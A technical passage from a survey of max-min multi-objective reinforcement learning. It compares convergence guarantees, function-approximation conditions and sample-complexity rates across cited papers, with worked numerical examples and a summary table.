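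The adversary can use multiplicative weights instead of a projected gradient step. If $\pi^*$ is the best reply to the average weights $\bar w$, adding the two players' regret bounds gives

$$L(\bar w)-\min_kJ_k(\bar\pi)\ \le\ \frac{R}{\sqrt{2T}}\left(\sqrt{\ln K}+\frac{\sqrt{\ln|A|}}{1-\gamma}\right)+\frac{2\sqrt{|A|\,\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the mixture of all the policies and $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is now the largest fitting error of any round. As before, errors of up to $\varepsilon_1$ in the adversary's estimated returns add $2\varepsilon_1$. So there is a max-min guarantee with linear function approximation that doesn't require a best-response oracle.

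With 16 rewards, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and returns between 0 and 10, the first term falls below 0.1 after about 900,000 rounds. That is far more than the 13,900 rounds of the averaging theorem, but a round here is one policy evaluation and two small updates instead of a full training run. The guarantee again covers only the mixture.

### What gradients guarantee for neural policies

When a neural network represents the policy, the payoff $\sum_kw_kJ_k(\pi_\theta)$ is still linear in the weights $w_k$ but can be an arbitrarily complicated function of $\theta$. The lowest return, $G(\theta)=\min_kJ_k(\pi_\theta)$, can then have many local maxima. General optimization theory offers convergence only to a near-stationary point. At an exactly stationary point, some weighted average of the gradients of the returns tied for lowest is zero, so no small change in $\theta$ raises all of them to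 first order.

*On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) analyzes the simplest algorithm, in which both players take one gradient step per round. Translated to this game, its iteration counts for reaching a point with stationarity error $\varepsilon$ grow as follows.

| Adversary's payoff | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the weights | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ |
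| With a smooth, strongly convex regularizer | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a linear payoff, these are a million and a hundred million iterations, ignoring constants. A quadratic regularizer on the weights satisfies the conditions for the second row, but the entropy bonus doesn't quite, because its gradient grows without bound as a weight approaches zero.

These results require the learner to be much slower than the adversary, whereas ERAM's tabular proof required the opposite. Lin, Jin and Jordan need a slow learner because they track its progress on $G$, and the computed gradient of $G$ is accurate only when the weights are close to the adversary's best reply.

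In a max-min game, however, a slow learner isn't really needed to keep the weights accurate, because the adversary has only $K$ numbers to choose and can compute its best reply exactly. With the entropy bonus, this turns the game into ordinary gradient ascent on

$$G_{\tau_w}(\theta)=-\tau_w\ln\sum_ke^{-J_k(\pi_\theta)/\tau_w}.$$

Its gradient is $\sum_kw_k\nabla J_k(\pi_\theta)$, where $w$ is the adversary's best reply. If the returns are smooth in $\theta$, so is this function, and standard results give the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate for exact gradients. A small $\tau_w$ makes the function more sharply curved, so it requires smaller steps.

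*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a similar scheme to train policies against the worst-case weights of a linear reward in traffic and pandemic simulations. In the tabular setting, its adversary has a closed-form best response. The paper states that a convergence bound is hard to derive directly and claims only that the policy reaches an approximate stationary point.

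#### Stationary points with low returns

An approximate stationary point can be far from max-min optimal even in a small problem. In the running example, suppose a softmax policy plays $a_3$ with probability 0.999 and splits the rest evenly between $a_1$ and $a_2$. Its lowest return is 1.0005, while the optimum is 1.5. With equal weights on the rewards, the gradient with respect to the three logits has a length of only 0.0006, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ are so rare that small changes in their logits hardly affect the returns. An algorithm that stops once the gradient's length is below 0.001 would stop here. Training could plausibly get stuck at such a policy, because compromise actions like $a_3$ give something on every reward and so are attractive early on.

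Global guarantees for general policies therefore need a further assumption. The usual one is gradient domination, which requires that, for any weights,

$$\max_{\theta'}\sum_kw_kJ_k(\pi_{\theta'})-\sum_kw_kJ_k(\pi_\theta)\ \le\ C\,\Big\|\nabla_\theta\sum_kw_kJ_k(\pi_\theta)\Big\|+\beta,$$

for some constants $C$ and $\beta$. With $\beta=0$, a policy with zero gradient is a best reply. If the weights are also the adversary's best reply, the pair is a saddle point and the policy is max-min optimal within its class. The condition is strong. In the example above, $C$ has to be at least about 800, and it grows without limit as $a_1$ and $a_2$ become rarer. The one-feature policy class violates the condition for every $C$ if $\beta$ is below $1/6$, because the gradient at $\theta=0$ and even weights is exactly zero while large $\theta$ would gain nearly $1/6$.

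Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use gradient domination to prove that the last policy converges to a global optimum for general parametrized policies, including Gaussian ones with continuous states and actions. Their problem has one cost to minimize and any number of constraints $J_i\le b_i$, and a quadratic penalty on the multipliers stabilizes the updates. With this penalty and the best multipliers, the learner minimizes

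$$J_0(\pi_\theta)+\frac{1}{2\omega}\sum_i\big(\max(0,\,J_i(\pi_\theta)-b_i)\big)^2,$$

where $\omega$ is the penalty coefficient. A max-min version would instead penalize the weights on a simplex, which the paper doesn't treat.

It also proves that, under additional conditions, training can end by switching off the policy's noise and deploying a deterministic policy. In max-min problems, this can hurt performance because the optimal policy may have to be randomized.

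### Approximating the Bellman equations instead

Another approach avoids nonconvexity by putting the Bellman equations themselves into the game. For a single reward, the optimal value function is the smallest $v$ that satisfies $v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')$ for all states and actions. The multipliers of these constraints are the state-action frequencies $d(s,a)$. The max-min problem adds the adversary's weights to the minimizing side:

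$$\min_{w\in\Delta,\ v}\ \max_{d\ge0}\ \sum_s\mu(s)v(s)+\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\Big[\sum_kw_kr_k(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')-v(s)\Big].$$

One player now chooses $w$ and $v$, and the other chooses $d$. Every term in the payoff except $\sum_s\mu(s)v(s)$ is a product of one variable from each player. The payoff is therefore linear in each player's choice, and it remains linear if $v$ and $d$ are linear combinations of features. The number of variables then depends on the number of features instead of states.

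The loss is that restricting $v$ weakens the flow equations. Define the flow error of $d$ at state $s$ as

$$F(s)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s|s',a)\,d(s',a)-\sum_ad(s,a).$$

If $v$ is unrestricted, the minimizing player can exploit any nonzero $F(s)$, so a solution must have $F=0$ everywhere. If $v(s)=\sum_i\theta_i\psi_i(s)$, that player can enforce only $\sum_sF(s)\psi_i(s)=0$ for each feature $\psi_i$, so the table $d$ may not correspond to any policy.

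As an extreme case, suppose the only value feature is a constant. The agent is in a room with reward $(0.3,0.3)$ per step, next to a locked room with reward $(1,1)$ per step. With this feature, the program constrains only the total of the frequencies, so for $\gamma=0.9$ its solution puts them all in the locked room and gives a lowest return of 10, while the true value is 3.

More generally, let $\pi_d$ be the policy obtained by normalizing $d$ in each state, and let $v_k^{\pi_d}$ be its true value function for reward $k$. Substituting the Bellman equation of $\pi_d$ gives

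$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)=J_k(\pi_d)-\sum_sF(s)\,v_k^{\pi_d}(s).$$

The left-hand side is the return that the program computes. It is correct if the value features can represent $v_k^{\pi_d}$, because the last sum is then zero. This leads to the coherence condition that any flow error the frequency features allow and the value features do not rule out must leave the returns unchanged. If the value features include a constant and approximate each $v_k^{\pi_d}$ to within $\varepsilon_v$, the computed returns are off by at most $2\varepsilon_v/(1-\gamma)$. The frequency features must also be able to represent a table close to a max-min solution. In max-min problems, the coherence condition must hold for all $K$ value functions, since an error in one computed return can hide the policy's poor performance on that reward.

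*Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (Shariff and Szepesvári, 2020) assumes a different condition for a single reward. The features only have to approximate the optimal value function to within $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, but every state's features must be a weighted average of the features of a small set of known core states. At each state it visits, the algorithm uses a simulator to solve a small program that keeps only the constraints for the core states and the current state. The resulting action has an expected shortfall of at most $20\gamma\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}/(1-\gamma)$, plus optimization error.

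Over a whole episode, the shortfalls can add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the bound for one decision. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}=0.01$, the bound is 1.8 for one decision and 18 for the policy. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, returns can differ by at most 20.

This planner could serve as the learner's best-response oracle in a max-min game, but the features would have to fit the optimal values for all the adversary's weights, not just for each reward separately. Suppose state A offers the three actions of the running example, state B gives rewards $(3,3)$ whatever the agent does, and the episode ends after one decision. For either reward alone, both states have an optimal value of 3, so a constant fits perfectly. With equal weights on the two rewards, the optimal values are 1.5 in A and 3 in B, and the best constant is off by 0.75.

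#### Neural networks in the Bellman game

When $v$ and $d$ are neural networks, the payoff is still linear in their outputs but not in their parameters. Multiplying just two parameters can break convexity. If $v=\theta_1\theta_2$, then $v=-1$ at both $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ but $v=0$ halfway between them, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Convergence of Primal-Dual Actor-Critic with Nonlinear Function Approximation*, prove convergence for a single-reward version of the Bellman game, in which one network represents values and others represent the policy and the distribution over states. After $N$ iterations, their error bound is of order $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$. They assume a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for the policy side, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed positive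 multiple of the shortfall from the best reply. They call this condition easy to verify, but softmax policies with unbounded logits don't satisfy it. In the example where the policy almost always plays $a_3$, the squared length of the gradient is about $4\times10^{-7}$, while the shortfall is 0.5. Making $a_1$ and $a_2$ rarer pushes the ratio of the first to the second towards zero.

### Recent guarantees for linear and general value classes

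Two 2026 papers prove convergence without gradient domination, but they assume structure in the transition probabilities or the value functions instead. Both also deal with exploration, which the bounds above leave out.

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) maximizes a concave function of the state-action frequencies. This seems to include max-min problems, since the minimum of several linear functions is concave. The algorithm also resembles the game. Each iteration uses the gradient of the utility at the current frequencies as a pseudo-reward and takes a natural policy gradient step on it. For the softened minimum $G_{\tau_w}$, this pseudo-reward would be exactly $\sum_kw_kr_k$, where the weights $w_k$ are the adversary's best reply.

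But their theorems appear to exclude the max-min objective. They require the utility to be differentiable and to be a sum of separate terms for each time step. They also require the gradient for each state-action pair to depend only on the frequency of that pair, or of a limited number of others. The minimum isn't differentiable. The softened version is, but the weights in its gradient depend on all $K$ returns, and so generally on every frequency. The restriction on the gradient allows the algorithm to compute the pseudo-reward without going through all states. Max-min learning doesn't need the restriction for this, because $K$ return estimates are enough.

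The guarantee covers linear and bilinear MDPs. In a linear MDP, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ is a linear function of known features of $(s,a)$, with unknown coefficients for each $s'$. A bilinear MDP also has known features for $s'$. The algorithm outputs a mixture of policies. In the version that reuses old data, its error includes a term for projecting each policy back into a class such as the log-linear policies, and this term doesn't shrink with more data.

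#### A last policy with function approximation

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, prove that the last policy is nearly optimal and nearly feasible. Their problem has one reward, constraints $J_i\ge b_i$ and episodes of $h$ steps. The policy receives an entropy bonus and the multipliers $u_i$ a quadratic penalty, both with coefficient $\tau$. Each round has three parts:

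1. Collect episodes and estimate the action values for the reward, the constraints and the entropy bonus, with an added bonus for uncertainty so that the policy explores.
2. Update the log-linear policy by fitting its change in logits to $\eta$ times the estimated values.
3. Update the multipliers by $u\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}\big[(1-\eta\tau)u-\eta(J-b)\big]$, where the projection keeps them in a bounded box.

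The second step fits only the differences between actions, on a small set of state-action pairs chosen in advance so that an accurate fit there guarantees accuracy everywhere. If the best fit is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ in any state, the loss per step is of order $\sqrt{d_a}\,\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$, where $d_a$ is the number of policy features. This bound avoids the distribution mismatch of the earlier one, but it requires the features to be good in every state, not just on average.

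The proof tracks a distance $\Phi_t$ to the regularized saddle point, which adds the KL divergence between the policies to half the squared distance between the multipliers. Leaving out some constants, it satisfies

$$\Phi_{t+1}\le(1-\eta\tau)\Phi_t+\eta\,(\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}+h\,\varepsilon_{\text{act}})+\eta^2C,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$ is the error in the estimated values, $\varepsilon_{\text{act}}$ the error from fitting the policy, and $C$ a bound on the size of the updates. The players' influences on each other largely cancel in this sum, because the game has a single payoff that one maximizes and the other minimizes. The proof therefore doesn't need the heavy regularization that ERAM's proof used to weaken the feedback between the players.

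The values can be linear in known features, as in a linear MDP, or come from a more general class. A general class has to contain the reward plus the expected next value for every bounded value function, not only for the values of policies the algorithm encounters. The number of episodes needed then depends on measures of the class's complexity instead of the number of states.

The final policy's shortfall and constraint violations are at most of order

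$$\varepsilon+\frac{h^{5/3}}{\xi^{1/3}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chosen accuracy and $\xi$ is the margin by which some policy satisfies all constraints. The cube root comes from a compromise over $\tau$. The fitting error contributes an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{act}}/\tau}$, and regularization adds a bias proportional to $\tau$, so the best $\tau$ is proportional to $\varepsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3}$. Small fitting errors can therefore have a large effect. With 10 steps, a margin of 1 and $\varepsilon_{\text{act}}=0.001$, the second term is 4.6 before constants, while returns lie between 0 and 10.

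#### None of these results covers max-min directly

Montenegro et al. and Tran et al. treat one objective with fixed constraint thresholds, and the utility class of Lin et al. seems to exclude the minimum. But one can apply the last-iterate theorem indirectly by giving the agent a main reward of zero, requiring $J_k\ge c$ for every $k$, and searching for the largest $c$ that the final policy can nearly meet. The margin $\xi$ is then the distance between $c$ and the max-min value, so the search has to stop short of the optimum. The best choice of margin gives an error floor of order $h^{5/4}\varepsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/4}$, which is worse than for a constrained problem with an ample margin. The number of episodes also grows with a power of $1/\xi$.

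A better approach would replace the box of multipliers with the simplex and drop the thresholds. The argument for $\Phi_t$ appears to need only a bounded convex set of multipliers, so it should still work. Slater's condition would no longer be necessary, and regularization would lower the max-min return by at most $\tau(h\ln|A|+\tfrac12)$. The error floor would again be proportional to $\varepsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3}$, but without division by a margin. The result would be a last-iterate theorem for max-min policies with function approximation, but neither paper states or proves it. It would still be limited to log-linear policies, since Tran and colleagues leave neural policies and value functions to future work.

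## How many samples the guarantees require

The adversary works with the $K$ returns of the current policy, and an algorithm that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate them from sampled episodes. A single episode gives a sample of every return, because the agent can record all $K$ rewards along the same path. If returns lie in $[0,R]$, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the rewards show that

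$$n=\frac{R^2}{2\delta^2}\ln\frac{2K}{p}$$

episodes are enough for all $K$ averages to be within $\delta$ of the true returns, except with probability $p$. The union bound works for dependent errors too, so the estimates can share episodes. With returns between 0 and 10, $\delta=0.1$ and $p=0.05$, one reward takes about 18,400 episodes, 16 rewards take 32,300 and a million rewards take 87,500. Computation still grows in proportion to $K$, since the algorithm has to add up each reward separately.

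The adversary in the averaging theorem can use far fewer samples if it runs only one episode of $\pi_t$ in round $t$ and uses that episode's returns in the multiplicative update. It chose $w_t$ before the episode, so the noise in the payoff averages out over the rounds. The noise in the $K$ running totals adds at most $R\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$ to the expected regret. This equals the Hedge bound, so the total bound doubles and the number of rounds needed quadruples. For 16 rewards and an accuracy of 0.1, that is about 55,500 episodes in total, instead of 32,300 episodes in each of 13,900 rounds. The earlier bound, in which measurement errors of $\varepsilon_1$ add $2\varepsilon_1$ to the result, requires more episodes because it allows for errors that all point the same way, which independent sampling errors don't.

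### The minimum of noisy estimates is too low

The smallest of several noisy estimates is too low on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. For 16 equal returns, each measured with an independent normal error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is about $1.77\sigma$ below the true value. Whether or not the normal errors are independent, the bias for $K$ returns is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, which is $2.35\sigma$ for $K = 16$.

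The bias nearly vanishes when one return is clearly the lowest. It is largest when the returns tie, as they often do by the end of max-min training. Using the same episodes to estimate every return can make the bias smaller or larger. If a bad episode lowers all returns by the same amount, there is no bias. But two roads that compete for green time tend to have opposite errors. For two tied returns, the bias is $0.56\sigma$ with independent errors and $0.80\sigma$ with exactly opposite ones.

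This affects experimental scores. Byeon and colleagues score a trained policy by the smallest of its average returns over 32 episodes. If each return has a standard deviation of $s$ per episode, then $\sigma=s/\sqrt{32}$, and a policy with 16 independent returns that have equal true means would score about $0.31s$ too low. Averaging the scores of several training runs doesn't remove this bias. One check is to pick the worst reward using half of the episodes and measure its return on the other half. On average, this second measurement is at or above the true minimum, while the usual score is at or below it.

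### ERAM's sample count

To count the samples that ERAM needs, Byeon and colleagues assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Their bound contains two symbols that are easy to confuse. The step-size parameter $\varepsilon$ is the fraction by which the learner moves its log-probabilities towards their target in each round. The target error $\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}$ is the allowed distance from the saddle point of the regularized game, in log-probabilities, weights and action values. The count follows in four steps:

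1. The error bound shrinks by a factor of at most $1-\varepsilon^2/2$ per round, so reaching $\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}$ takes about $\tfrac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}}$ rounds.
2. Value estimates that are off by $\delta$ introduce new error in every round, while each round removes only a fraction of order $\varepsilon^2$ of the accumulated error. The final error therefore contains a term $D\delta/\varepsilon^2$, where $D$ doesn't depend on $\delta$, and $\delta$ has to be of order $\varepsilon^2\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}$.
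3. Estimating the values of one policy for one reward to within $\delta$ takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\delta^2)$ samples per state-action pair. With this $\delta$ and $K$ rewards, a round takes about $K/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^4\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}^2)$.
4. Multiplying by the number of rounds gives

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{K}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^6\,\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}^2}\right)\ \text{samples per state-action pair},$$

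where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

A more accurate result doesn't require a smaller $\varepsilon$, so the sixth power is less of a problem than it looks. But the proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be no larger than $96(1-\gamma)/313$ when values are estimated, which is about 0.031 at $\gamma=0.9$. At that value of $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, with two rewards and $\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}=0.1$, the formula gives $2.4\times10^{14}$ samples per state-action pair, before constants. The count also includes the square of a factor $1/(\tau(1-\gamma))$ from the constant $D$. Altogether, the count grows with the eleventh power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

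The factor $K$ in the sample bound arises because the analysis draws fresh samples for every reward. One simulated transition could serve all the rewards, so sharing samples and applying a union bound would reduce this factor to $\log K$. The theorem would still only bound the distance to the regularized saddle point. Under its condition on $\tau_w$, that point is close to the solution for the average reward, so the bound doesn't establish how many samples are needed to learn a max-min policy.

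### When the weights come from noisy returns

A policy-gradient method can also maximize a concave function $f$ of the return vector directly. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta f(J(\pi_\theta))=\sum_k\partial_kf(J(\pi_\theta))\,\nabla_\theta J_k(\pi_\theta),$$

so the partial derivatives $\partial_kf$ take the place of the adversary's weights. For the softened minimum $G_{\tau_w}$, they are exactly the adversary's best reply, $w_k\propto e^{-J_k/\tau_w}$.

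The algorithm computes these weights from estimated returns. Because the weights are a nonlinear function of the returns, they are generally biased even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose two returns differ by 2 and $\tau_w=1$. The reward with the higher return should get a weight of 0.12. If the measured difference has a normal error with standard deviation 2, the computed weight is 0.22 on average, almost twice what it should be.

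*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) gave the first guarantee for a model-free method of this kind, with a sample count of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trace the fourth power to the biased weights. If the partial derivatives of $f$ are Lipschitz, weights computed from $B$ episodes have a bias at most of order $1/\sqrt B$, so keeping the bias below $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes in every iteration. Learning from a single reward avoids this problem because $f$ is then linear and its derivative is constant.

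They reduce the total to $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in two ways. The simpler way also requires the second derivatives of $f$ to be Lipschitz. The first-order effect of the noise on the weights then averages to zero and the bias falls to order $1/B$, so an ordinary natural policy gradient method needs about $1/\varepsilon$ iterations with $1/\varepsilon$ episodes each.

The other way, multilevel Monte Carlo, needs only Lipschitz first derivatives. In each iteration, the algorithm draws a level $q$ with probability $2^{-q}$ and collects $2^q$ episodes. It computes the weights from one episode, then adds a correction equal to $2^q$ times the difference between the weights from all $2^q$ episodes and those from the first half. If $2^q$ exceeds a limit $B_{\max}$, it collects only one episode and skips the correction. The multiplier $2^q$ cancels the probability of drawing that level, so on average the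 one-episode weights and the corrections add up to the weights from the largest batch. With $B_{\max}=1{,}024$, the bias is the same as with 1,024 episodes per iteration, but the algorithm collects only about 10 on average.

The correction increases the variance. For the softened minimum, the corrected weights still sum to one, but some can be negative, so an individual update may push a return down. The algorithm therefore takes small steps, proportional to $\varepsilon$ up to a logarithmic factor, and averages out the noise over many iterations.

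#### The minimum itself

Neither theorem covers the plain minimum. Its partial derivatives are 1 for the reward with the lowest return and 0 for the others, so they jump when a different reward's return becomes the lowest. At a max-min policy with tied returns, even the slightest noise can cause this jump.

The softened minimum is smooth enough for both theorems, but it can differ from the true minimum by up to $\tau_w\ln K$. Keeping this error within $\varepsilon$ requires $\tau_w$ to be about $\varepsilon/\ln K$. The weights then become very sensitive to the returns, and the variance bound for the multilevel estimator grows with $1/\tau_w^2$. Inserting this into the convergence bound again gives about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples.

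The game avoids the bias because it doesn't recompute the weights from scratch. Once the adversary fixes $w_t$, the learner's gradient is linear in the returns, so fresh episodes estimate it without this bias. Ganesh and Aggarwal's convergence argument seems to extend to weights that change between rounds. The extended argument, combined with the single-episode adversary from the start of this section, would give a rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the minimum itself, though their paper doesn't treat this case.

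The result would also be weaker because the game only bounds the lowest return of the mixture, and each policy in the mixture may have a low return for some reward. Ganesh and Aggarwal bound the average of $f(J(\pi_t))$ over the policies, so a single policy drawn at random from the run is good in expectation.

Their theorems also leave an error of $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ measures how well the policy class can represent the ideal update. This term is zero for a softmax policy with one parameter per state-action pair, but that class violates the assumption that the Fisher matrix is never close to singular. The matrix is always singular for this class because adding a constant to all the logits in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

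### One dataset for every weighting

With a simulator, the learner doesn't need new data in each round. The algorithm in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* samples every state-action pair equally often in a single initial phase, then returns a near-optimal policy for any weights on request. The first section gave the nearly tight bound on the number of queries, $\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\min\{|S|,\log(eK)\}$ up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds for all weights simultaneously, including weights that an adversary chooses after seeing the results.

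*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* approximates each mixed reward $\sum_kw_kr_k$ by a plain average of a few original rewards. If one draws rewards at random with probabilities $w$, some set of about $\ln(4|S||A|)/(2\eta^2)$ draws has an average within $\eta$ of the mixed reward at every state and action. For 40 state-action pairs and $\eta=0.1$, 254 draws are enough, however large $K$ is. There are at most $K^{254}$ such averages, and the logarithm of this number grows only with $\log K$. A more straightforward proof would apply a union bound over a fine grid on the simplex of weights, but the number of grid points is exponential in $K$, so the number of samples would grow in proportion to $K$.

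A very small $\eta$ would again require many samples. The proof therefore uses a sequence of increasingly fine approximations and shows that each correction has a smaller variance than the last, which offsets the growing number of averages.

The bound describes how the number of samples grows, but doesn't give a practical sample size. With ten states, four actions, 16 rewards, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 380,000 samples per state-action pair. The theorem behind the $\log(eK)$ term has an explicit constant of $2^{20}$ and further logarithms. With these included, it requires about $1.3\times10^{15}$ for a success probability of 3/4.

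#### From the right value to the right policy

The same proof shows that the estimated model gives accurate optimal values for all weights at once. If the estimate $\hat L(w)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $L(w)$ for every $w$, then $\min_w\hat L(w)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the max-min value. Small errors in the weights have little effect on $L$ because, with rewards between 0 and 1, $L$ changes by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the total change in the weights.

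The indeterminacy described earlier still affects the policy, because the method returns deterministic policies. In the running example, the dataset gives the right value of 1.5 but a policy whose lowest return is 0.

The averaging theorem solves this, with the dataset as the best-response oracle. In each round, the learner looks up a near-optimal policy for the current weights, which costs no new samples. The adversary runs one episode of that policy. By the earlier calculation, this takes about $\ln K/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. An episode needs about $1/(1-\gamma)$ simulated steps, up to a logarithm, before discounting makes the rest negligible. The adversary's total is therefore of order

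$$\frac{\ln K}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

without the factor $|S||A|$. Unless $\ln K$ exceeds $|S|^2|A|$, the dataset remains the main cost. A simulator can thus produce a max-min mixture at the same order of cost as serving every weighting. If the learner instead collected fresh data in each round, the total would grow with $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

Max-min learning may not need all of this data, because it has to produce only one mixture, while the lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for every weighting. But if all $K$ rewards are identical, the max-min problem is an ordinary MDP, which takes about $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ queries. Ignoring other logarithmic factors, max-min learning could therefore reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of $\min\{|S|,\log(eK)\}$, which is 3.8 for 16 rewards and at least four states.

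### Learning without a simulator

An agent that learns online can't jump to an arbitrary state and has to explore to reach it. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study a tabular learner that receives new weights before every episode, possibly from an adversary. Compared with the best policy for each episode's weights, its total regret over $N$ episodes of $h$ steps is of order

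$$\sqrt{\min\{K,|S|\}\,h^2|S||A|\,N}.$$

Pairing the learner with the single-episode adversary in the max-min game gives a mixture within $\varepsilon$ of the max-min value after about $\min\{K,|S|\}\,h^2|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With ten states, four actions, 16 rewards, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 4 million episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

It isn't settled whether the number of samples must grow in proportion to $K$ when there are fewer rewards than states. Wu and colleagues also study an agent that explores before it knows the weights, and they state a lower bound with the same factor $\min\{K,|S|\}$. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* disputes the proof. If the weights' absolute values sum to one, all actions in the proof's construction score within $2\varepsilon/K$ of each other,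 so an algorithm can choose any of them and still be accurate enough.

The same paper cites an online algorithm by Chen and Zhang that learns a good policy for each of $K$ known rewards in about $|S||A|h^3\log K/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which grows only logarithmically with $K$. But these policies aren't enough for max-min, which may need a compromise action that is optimal for none of the rewards, as in the earlier example where $a_3$ gave $(2,2)$.

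*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) develops algorithms for Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from a set of targets, $\max_k\lambda_k(z_k-J_k)$. With equal weights $\lambda_k$ and a common target $z_k$, this is the max-min problem. Varying the weights can reach every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy, meaning one where no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. Weighted sums miss some of these policies, such as $a_3$ in the running example. The paper also analyzes a smooth version of the criterion.

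For linear MDPs, Hu and Yu study both adversarial preferences and exploration before the preferences are known, according to *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*. They require the adversarial preferences to be predictable, which usually means that the preferences depend only on the past, as the weights in a max-min game do.

#### The price of a good last policy

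All the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rates for the game apply to a mixture of policies. For constrained MDPs, Müller and colleagues showed that the last policy of an online tabular algorithm reaches error $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-14}$ episodes. Tran and colleagues reduce this to $\varepsilon^{-6}$ when the policy class introduces no fitting error. Halving the error multiplies the number of episodes by 4 at the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate, 64 at $\varepsilon^{-6}$, and 16,384 at $\varepsilon^{-14}$.

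A rough calculation with the recursion from the previous section gives the same sixth power. If the algorithm reuses all its old data, its value estimates have error of order $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ episodes. Regularization with coefficient $\tau$ turns this into a policy error of order $\sqrt{1/(\tau\sqrt N)}$ and adds a bias of order $\tau$. Keeping the bias below $\varepsilon$ requires $\tau\approx\varepsilon$, and the policy error then falls below $\varepsilon$ once $N\approx\varepsilon^{-6}$. The simplex version suggested earlier for max-min problems would probably have the same exponent, since it uses the same regularization.

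### The rates side by side

The table omits constants and logarithms other than those in $K$. The two rows for max-min mixtures are the combinations derived above.

| Result | Access | Function class | Objective | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* | Simulator | Tabular | Every weighted sum | A policy for any weights | $\frac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\min\{\lvert S\rvert,\log(eK)\}$ queries |
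| The same dataset with an adversary | Simulator | Tabular | Max-min | Mixture | Same order, unless $\ln K>\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert$ |
| Byeon and colleagues | Simulator | Tabular | Regularized max-min game | Last policy | $\frac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert K}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^6\varepsilon_{\text{acc}}^2}$ queries |
| Wu and colleagues with an adversary | Online episodes | Tabular | Max-min | Mixture | $\min\{K,\lvert S\rvert\}\,h^2\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
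| Chen and Zhang | Online episodes | Tabular | Each reward separately | $K$ policies | $\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert h^3\log K/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* | Episodes of the current policy | Parametrized policies | Smooth concave function | $\varepsilon$-optimal policy | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples |
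| Ganesh and Aggarwal | Episodes of the current policy | Parametrized policies | Smooth concave function | Average over all policies | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, plus a fixed class error |
| Tran and colleagues | Online episodes | Tabular | One reward with constraints | Last policy | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes |

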